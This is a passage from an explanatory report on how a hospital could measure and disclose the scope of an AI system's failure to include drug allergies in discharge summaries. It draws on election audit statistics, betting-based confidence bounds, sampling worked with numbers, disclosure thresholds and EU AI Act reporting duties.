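
After a rejection, the hospital should review every summary inside the boundary, or search them all if there are too many to read. It should also warn doctors if it hasn't already. It shouldn't draw a second sample in the hope of a better result, because that would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

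The hospital also should not scale up the error rate from a rejected sample. Suppose reviewers stop after finding two bad summaries in 80. That rate is 2.5%, which would mean 6,000 bad summaries in the whole population. But the test stops early when bad summaries happen to come early, so their share at that point tends to be too high. The hospital needs an estimation method that accounts for this stopping rule.

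### Bounds that hold at every moment

A *confidence sequence* gives a new range for the true rate after every summary. At 95% confidence, there is at least a 95% chance that every one of those ranges contains the true rate, so reviewers can check the range as often as they like and stop at any time. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies the method to election audits. Officials can stop sampling ballots once the lower bound on the winner's share of the vote passes one half.

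The ranges can come from betting games like the one for unseen kinds of failure. To test whether 1% of summaries could be bad, the gambler bets $1 that the rate is lower. The money grows by 0.91% after each good summary and shrinks by 90% after each bad one. If the rate is 1%, the game is fair, so the gambler again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the hospital can rule out a rate of 1%. This takes 332 summaries if all of them are good.

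This is Wald's ratio turned upside down, without the limit for rejection. To get an upper bound, the hospital runs a similar game for every possible rate at the same time. After each summary, the money in the game for rate *m* becomes:

new amount = old amount × (1 + *b* × (*m* − *x*))

Here *x* is 1 for a bad summary and 0 for a good one, and *b* sets the size of the bet. In the game above, *m* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.909. The gambler may change *b* during the game but must choose it before seeing the next result. The hospital rules out each rate whose game has reached $20, and the highest rate left is the upper bound. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) developed this approach for any quantity with known limits, so it also works for invoices that are only partly wrong.

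Being able to stop at any time makes the bounds somewhat wider. With *b* fixed at 0.909, 300 good summaries give an upper bound of 1.1%, compared with 0.99% for a sample of fixed size. If one of the 300 is bad, the bounds are 1.9% and 1.6% respectively. The difference seems small enough to accept for a team that doesn't know how many summaries it will have time to read.

### Financial audits guided by predictions

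*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of bets to company accounts. The auditor estimates what share of an account's value is wrong, and keeps checking transactions until the 95% confidence interval for that share is narrow enough, say 5 percentage points wide. An AI system has already predicted how wrong each transaction is, but nobody knows how accurate its predictions are for this company.

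Ideally, the auditor would draw each transaction with a probability proportional to the size of its error. Suppose an account contains two errors, one of €30 and one of €10. The auditor draws the first with a probability of 3/4 and the second with a probability of 1/4, then divides the drawn error by its probability. Either draw gives €40, the true total, so a single draw would be enough.

The auditor doesn't know the true errors before the audit, so Shekhar and colleagues use the AI's predictions instead. Dividing each sampled error by its probability of being selected corrects for the uneven sampling. But the method needs a guarantee of how far off the predictions can be, such as within 10% of the true error for every transaction. Without a tight guarantee, the bounds have to allow for the worst case and become very wide.

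When the quality of the predictions is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues draw transactions in proportion to their recorded value and use the predictions only to adjust the estimate. As results come in, the method estimates how closely the predictions follow the real errors and weights them accordingly. The bounds stay valid even if the predictions are useless.

In simulations, good predictions greatly reduced the number of transactions to check, and bad ones had little effect. But the accounts were artificial, some with only 200 transactions. Shekhar and colleagues also generated the predictions by adding noise to the true answers, whereas a real AI system may make the same mistake across a whole type of transaction. The audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped pay for the research, so there is some commercial interest in trying the method on real accounts.

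The hospital should probably use the more cautious version. If it used its classifier's scores to choose which summaries to check, low scores could keep those involving allergies in scanned letters out of the sample, as low harm scores could. Each bad summary of that kind that reviewers did find would have to represent many others, so the estimate would vary widely from sample to sample.

Researchers have since applied betting-based bounds to AI testing, as in Li and colleagues' 2026 bound on new kinds of failure. Later election research includes *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits*, which examines how officials list and select ballots.

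In November 2025, the Colorado Secretary of State said that the state had held one of these audits in every election since 2017 and had never found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system. According to the same office, one county needed four rounds of auditing in 2018 because of human error in pulling the ballots.

### What happens if the evidence is weak

Wald's test can end in either of two decisions, but an election audit can stop early only to confirm the winner, as *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) points out. BRAVO, a common method for ballot polling, uses Wald's ratio but drops the limit that would stop sampling without confirming the winner. If the evidence for the winner stays weak, officials keep drawing ballots until they have counted them all.

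Under the version of BRAVO in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), officials can also switch from sampling to a full count at any time, for example if that would be quicker. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that this can't increase the risk of leaving a wrong winner in place. Ending the audit early without enough evidence would increase that risk.

Many reviews of AI failures and other institutional failures have the opposite default and end unless somebody finds a reason to continue. Butler Snow widened its search only after a hearing, and Michigan's agency did so only after a congressman asked. A two-stage Medicare audit also stops unless its small first sample contains enough errors.

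The default matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the hospital has checked 100 random summaries and found nothing wrong. In the betting game, the gambler's $1 has grown to $2.47, short of the $20 needed to stop, so under the election rule the hospital keeps checking. Under the usual incident rule, the hospital closes the case because it has found no further failures. If 1% of its summaries are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain no bad ones 37% of the time, and the hospital will then close the case with about 2,400 bad summaries in its files. Under the election rule, the chance of stopping wrongly is at most 5%, however long the checking takes.

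The defaults also give teams different incentives. If a case closes when nobody finds anything, a team can close it quickly by checking very little. If it ends in a complete review unless the evidence is good, the team has to check carefully to avoid reading everything.

The main objection to the election rule is how much work it can require. At five minutes each, reading 240,000 summaries would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of one person's work. That is far too much for a misspelled ward name, where closing the case by default is sensible. Elections are also unusual because the law can require a full count, and officials have to be ready for one. A hospital that promises a complete review it doesn't have the staff to finish will probably find an excuse to stop.

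For a missing allergy, the hospital could choose a smaller fallback that it can carry out. If the evidence isn't good enough by an agreed date, staff would read all 40,000 summaries for patients with a recorded drug allergy, which would take about 3,300 hours, and run a search over the other 200,000. The hospital should write down this plan, its budget and the name of the person responsible before anyone samples the first summary.

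## A procedure for an AI incident, worked with numbers

The hospital can combine these methods into the ten-step procedure below, which adapts what auditors, blood services and the other fields do. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on a real AI incident.

| Step | What the hospital should have at the end |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve and contain | Copies of the logs, and a warning on suspect summaries |
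| 2. Define the defect | A written rule that covers the hard cases |
| 3. Follow the outputs | A list of every place the summaries went |
| 4. Propose causes | Rival explanations, each with its own boundary |
| 5. Check the sampling frame | A list that agrees with an independent count |
| 6. Sample | An estimate and an upper bound for each group |
| 7. Search | The names of affected patients |
| 8. Decide | A complete review, a larger sample or a stop |
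| 9. Notify | Warnings to doctors and patients |
| 10. Report | A public statement of the scope and its limits |

Some steps overlap, and the first warnings should go out on the first day. The *Look-back Review Guideline Process Checklist* from Ireland's health service, the HSE, follows a similar order for medical errors. Experts assess the risk, reviewers then audit cases within an agreed scope, and the service recalls patients.

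### The first day

The most urgent job is to preserve records, because AI suppliers often delete them automatically. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If the hospital's supplier deletes records after 30 days, every day of delay loses another day of evidence, so the hospital should ask within hours for deletion to be suspended.

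The hospital should keep the inputs and settings needed for re-runs. It should also keep the outputs and each user's identity, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping a log of changes to the system. The hospital should copy the index patient's record before anyone corrects it.

Containment shouldn't wait until the cause is known. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause can take weeks and recommends a containment plan for every system before launch. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes. To contain the failure, the hospital could have pharmacists write the allergy section of every new summary.

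That would protect only future patients, and the old summaries can still do harm, so the hospital should also put the removable allergy warning on all 240,000 of them.

### Defining the fault and following the copies

A defect definition might read: "When the system wrote the summary, the patient's record stated a drug allergy, and the summary names neither the drug nor its class." The first clause excludes allergies added to the record later, such as one a nurse entered a week after the summary was written. The hospital could count doubtful allergies as allergies and record any that the system invented as a separate fault. Two pharmacists should try the rule on about 30 summaries and settle their disagreements before sampling begins.

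Meanwhile, other staff list where the summaries went. Family doctors have copies, and so may pharmacies, patients' online accounts, specialists who received referral letters, and other AI systems. For each place, the hospital should note whether it can correct the copy itself or must ask someone else to do it. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an older guide from a privacy association, tells organizations to look for affected "downstream" systems but doesn't explain how to find them.

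### Rival explanations

Suppose a nurse had typed the index patient's allergy into the admission notes, and nobody had entered it in the allergy field. The hospital had changed to a new model version some months earlier. The obvious explanation is that the new version overlooks allergies in free text, but there are others. The counts here are invented:

| Explanation | Summaries inside its boundary | Quick test |
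|---|---|---|
| The new version overlooks allergies in free text | 12,000 with free-text allergies since the change | Re-run the index record many times on both versions |
| Both versions overlook them | 31,000 with free-text allergies from any date | Sample those from before the change |
| The system cuts off long records | 9,000 with long records | Read the stored text that the model received |
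| A doctor deleted the allergy | 700 that the same doctor edited | Compare the draft with the signed summary |

If both versions are at fault, the boundary grows by 19,000 summaries. A general sample would barely test this, because only about 25 of 300 summaries drawn from everything outside the 12,000 would come from those 19,000. If 2% of the 19,000 were bad, there would be about a 60% chance that all 25 were good. Drawing 149 from the 19,000 alone would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad summary at that rate, and would take about 12 hours of work.

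Suppose all 149 are good, and the other quick tests also point to the new version. The hospital now has a reasonable boundary of 12,000 summaries, but it found them by searching the records for allergy terms. That search could have missed a misspelled drug or a scanned letter, so the other 228,000 summaries still need checking.

Microsoft also warns in a blog post on AI incidents that investigators may never isolate a single cause, and that the response shouldn't stall while they try. A random sample gives a valid estimate even if no one has explained the fault.

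### Where the uncertainty is

Before drawing the sample, the hospital compares its list with its discharge records. Suppose the records show that the system wrote 240,600 summaries before the index failure, 600 more than are on the list. The missing 600 came from a clinic whose old computer system no longer works. The hospital should ask the doctors of those patients to check the patients' allergies.

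Reviewers then check 300 random summaries from the free-text group and 300 from the other 228,000. The hospital has planned to look at the larger group's results twice, after 300 summaries and after 3,000. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each look, so the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%.

| Group | Checked | Bad | Estimated total | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 with free-text allergies since the change | 300 | 6 | 240 | about 470 |
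| Other 228,000, first look | 300 | 0 | 0 | about 2,800 |
| Other 228,000, second look | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | about 280 |

After the first look, most of the uncertainty is in the group that looks clean. That group could contain up to 2,800 bad summaries, about six times the upper bound for the free-text group, because it is so much larger that a rate of 1.2% there produces far more bad summaries than a rate of 4% in the free-text group.

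About one in 50 summaries in the free-text group is bad, and the group's 12,000 summaries are a manageable number, so reviewers should read all of them. At five minutes each, the remaining 11,700 take 975 hours. In the larger group, reviewers should extend the sample to 3,000, which takes another 225 hours. Ten pharmacists each spending 30 hours a week on this could finish both jobs in four weeks.

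The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the larger sample contains bad summaries. Finding one bad summary among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 280 to about 420, and finding two would raise it to about 550. Reviewers should look for the cause of each one, search any new group of summaries that the cause may have affected, and take a fresh sample from the rest.

Even with no bad summaries in 3,000, the bound of 280 is higher than the 240 estimated for the free-text group. Lowering the bound to 28 would take about 30,000 clean summaries in total, which means another 2,250 hours of review, and the hospital still wouldn't know which patients to call.

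### From a bound to a list of patients

The hospital therefore also searches the other 228,000 summaries with software that compares the allergies in each record with those in the summary. Pharmacists check the summaries it flags and confirm that 40 are bad. The sample of 3,000, drawn from the whole group, set a limit of about 280 bad summaries, so no more than about 240 should remain unfound.

Suppose the full review of the free-text group finds 251 bad summaries, close to the estimate. An independent colleague had planted 59 summaries with deleted allergies, and the reviewers caught all of them, so they probably catch at least 95% of such omissions. At 95%, they would have missed about 13 real omissions. With the index failure, the hospital now knows of 292 affected patients.

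This hospital needed several methods for one incident. The right choice depends mainly on how serious the fault is, how rare it is, and whether the organization can trace the people who received the outputs:

| Harm from one bad output | How common the fault is | Can the owner trace recipients? | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Any rate | Either | Random sample |
| Serious | Common in a group small enough to read | Yes | Complete review |
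| Serious | Rare, with a sign that software can find | Yes | Targeted search, plus a random sample of what it passes |
| Serious | Rare or unknown, with no such sign or with outputs missing | Yes | Tracing of recipients, who get a warning or a check |
| Serious | Any rate | No | Public warning, plus a random sample if outputs survive |

The hospital needs to trace the patients behind the clinic's 600 lost summaries, since it knows who they are but can't read what the system wrote. A public chatbot that gave wrong drug doses to anonymous users would need a public warning. A random sample is enough on its own only when the harm is slight.

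### Warning people before the count is known

Under the Veterans Health Administration's handbook *Disclosure of Adverse Events* (2012), American veterans' hospitals were to consider large-scale disclosure to patients when they discovered that a harmful or potentially harmful event was a systems issue affecting several patients rather than an isolated case. Six bad summaries in a random sample of 300 would clearly meet that condition. A 2018 directive replaced the handbook and also covers large-scale disclosure, according to the veterans' system's inspector general, VA OIG.

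Fierce Healthcare's *Don't cover up large-scale adverse events* reports that the system's advisory board favored disclosure if at least one patient in 10,000 could expect health effects that needed treatment. It adds that hospitals may have to disclose an event before they know its full scope, because they usually find firm evidence of harm only after a lookback has begun.

The hospital can apply the one-in-10,000 threshold to its two groups. With 2% of free-text summaries bad, that group reaches the threshold if only one in 200 of the affected patients comes to harm. If the larger group has 280 bad summaries, one in 12 of the affected patients would have to come to harm for it to do so. The case for an early warning is therefore much stronger in the free-text group. The threshold shouldn't settle the question alone, and Fierce Healthcare notes a concern that the board might rely on it too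 heavily.

The hospital can also estimate the risk of delay. Suppose each of the 240 patients has a one in 1,000 chance each week of receiving the drug that their summary should have included a warning about. If nobody acts during the four-week review, about one of them will receive it.

So the hospital should notify people before the count is finished if they can act on the warning and a false alarm would do little harm. Family doctors meet both conditions because they can check an allergy in a minute, so the hospital should contact the doctors of all 12,000 patients immediately. It should phone each affected patient on the day a reviewer confirms the error. Writing to all 12,000 patients would alarm about 49 unaffected patients for each affected one, so the hospital could write only to those whose summaries reviewers can't check within, say, two weeks. The Clinical Excellence Commission's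 *Lookback* page, from New South Wales in Australia, likewise describes the lookback process as covering patients who "may have been" affected.

Legal review can delay a warning for months. In February 2026, Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ reported on a review of 91 patients who had orthopedic surgery as children. The health service was calling back 62 of them as a precaution and said there was no immediate risk. The Irish Examiner's *What have we learnt about spinal care at Children's Health Ireland?* reported that the service had held the findings since September and blamed "protracted legal discussions". If the error is a missing penicillin allergy, a five-month wait could be fatal. The hospital should have its lawyers approve a standard warning letter before any incident.

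### A model scope statement

After the review, the hospital could publish something like this:

> Our AI system left drug allergies out of some discharge summaries. We know of 292 affected patients and have reached 281 of them. We read all 12,000 summaries written since the system's last update for patients whose allergies appear only in typed notes, and found 251 with an allergy missing. Our reviewers may have missed about a dozen more. We searched the other 228,000 summaries by computer and found 40 with an allergy missing. We also checked 3,000 of those 228,000 at random and found none. We are 95% confident that no more than about 240 bad summaries remain in this group, and the true number may be much lower. We could not recover 600 summaries from one clinic, so we have asked those patients' doctors to check their allergies. We have not checked for other kinds of error, and we cannot trace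 every copy of a summary. Your summary could still be wrong even if you have not heard from us, so we ask you to have your doctor check your allergies.

The fault rate was 2% among patients with free-text allergies. A press officer might prefer to say that the fault affected "about 0.1% of summaries", which would be accurate for the known cases (292 out of 240,000, or 0.12%) but would hide that higher rate.

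The hospital should date the statement and publish a provisional version early. If the final count is higher, readers can then see whether the hospital widened the boundary, changed the defect definition or finished more of the work.

### What AI incident guidance says about scope

Recent guidance on AI incidents recognizes the problem of scope but offers little help with measuring it. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that an organization may overestimate or underestimate how far an incident extends. It recommends better records of what the system did and better ways to shut off only the faulty part. It doesn't describe how to sample past outputs, and it sets no sample sizes.

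Microsoft's blog post warns that a gap in a safety filter can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one. It recommends reducing active harm within the first hour, then using automation over the next 24 hours to analyze patterns across thousands of related items. The company's checklist says severity should reflect who is affected. Neither document gives a sample size or a way to estimate what the automated analysis missed.

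The same gap appears elsewhere. Brennen lists nine topics for an AI incident policy, including how to reproduce an incident and how to protect the evidence, but none covers the search for earlier bad outputs. Ezell and colleagues focus on finding causes and on the records investigators need. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has boxes for the number of people affected and the incident's duration, but whoever fills it in still needs a way to estimate them.

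The gap probably exists because much of this guidance builds on computer security, where investigators can often use logs to find which accounts an intruder opened. Logs can also show which summaries an AI system wrote, but after a fault someone still has to decide which ones are bad.

### European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act requires some of these steps for *high-risk* systems, which include certain sensitive uses and some products that already need safety approval. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. Under the Act, the hospital is a *deployer* because it uses the system, and the company that supplies the system is the *provider*.

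| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Deployers, for logs they control | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Suspend a system that may present a risk, and tell the supplier and the authorities | Deployers | The same dates |
| Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, or make sure the provider does | Distributors | The same dates |
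| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Providers | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union set the later dates in an amendment of July 2026. The 2027 date applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among those products. Software that only drafts discharge summaries might not count as high-risk, so the hospital would need legal advice.

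Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a type of system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until August 2, 2030 to comply.

The amendment didn't change the start date for serious-incident reporting, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as August 2, 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. But the amendment did delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

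According to the certification company AI CERTs, a provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. All of these periods are shorter than the hospital's four-week review, but the Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and if it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the hospital.

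The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reports should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. A report that six summaries in a random sample of 300 were bad would be good evidence of a pattern, unlike a report on the index failure alone. The Act doesn't require deployers to search old outputs, so a hospital could suspend the system, notify everyone it has to and still leave 292 bad summaries in circulation.

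### Is six months of logs enough?

Six months is too short a time to keep logs when faults are rare. With 50 random checks a month, a fault in 0.1% of summaries has only a 26% chance of being found within six months. About three times in four, the hospital would start deleting records from the beginning of the fault before it found the first bad summary. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident in its security tests, and a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted the evidence by then.

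Keeping every log for years would create privacy problems, because the logs contain patients' medical details. Data protection law overrides the Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict. Microsoft points out that privacy settings such as minimal logging also limit what investigators can learn later, and advises organizations to resolve this tension before an incident.

As a compromise, the hospital could keep some records longer than others. The version, prompt template, date and recipient take up little space and reveal much less than the full text. The hospital could keep those for ten years, as American blood services do with their records, and delete most of the full inputs after a year. It could also keep the full inputs and outputs for a random 1% of summaries, or 2,400 of 240,000, under stricter access controls. If reviewers later found no bad summaries in that sample, the upper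 bound on the share of bad summaries for the whole period would be about 0.12%, or 300 summaries. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe.

Missing records make the review larger. If nobody had recorded which version wrote each summary, the hospital couldn't tell the 12,000 free-text summaries written since the change apart from the 19,000 written before it. To be safe, it would have to read all 31,000, which would take nearly 1,600 extra hours. Sampled summaries with no source record would also raise the upper bound, because under the auditors' rule they count as bad.

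### When the supplier has the records

The hospital may not control the records it needs. In a hypothetical scenario from the Japanese guide, an AI agent sends an unauthorized shipment. The model's developer says "the model is normal", the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and the customer can't find the cause.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The hospital isn't a party to that agreement, so its own contract with the provider should require notice of every version change, a halt to deletion within hours of a request, and access to old versions for re-runs. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office can order some companies to keep data, but this power mostly excludes AI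 in regulated products such as medical devices.

If the supplier refuses to help, the hospital can still sample the summaries in its own files and estimate how many are bad. It will have more trouble drawing the boundary, because it may not know when the supplier changed the model. It could sample each month separately and look for a jump in the error rate, but that takes many more checks.

### Reasons to find little

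People who investigate an AI fault often have reasons to hope for a low estimate of how far it extends. The hospital may fear lawsuits, the supplier may owe a refund, and the manager in charge may have chosen the system. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses to AI incidents reported in thousands of media articles. Their categories include "Avoidance & Denial", and they argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need. They base this argument on theories of accidents and crisis communication. They recorded how organizations responded but did not measure whether the responses worked.

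An investigation can underestimate how far a failure extends even when everyone involved is honest. A narrow defect definition, a list that leaves out one clinic, or a sample that stops at 300 could each cause this. The hospital should therefore have someone who doesn't answer to the system's owner approve the defect definition, draw the sample and plant the test errors. It should also adopt the election auditors' default of checking until the evidence is good enough to stop.

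The law can slightly reduce the fear of reporting. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has clarified that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But a patient's lawyer can still use the facts in a report, so the hospital's board should commit to publishing the scope statement, and should do so before anyone knows what number it will contain.
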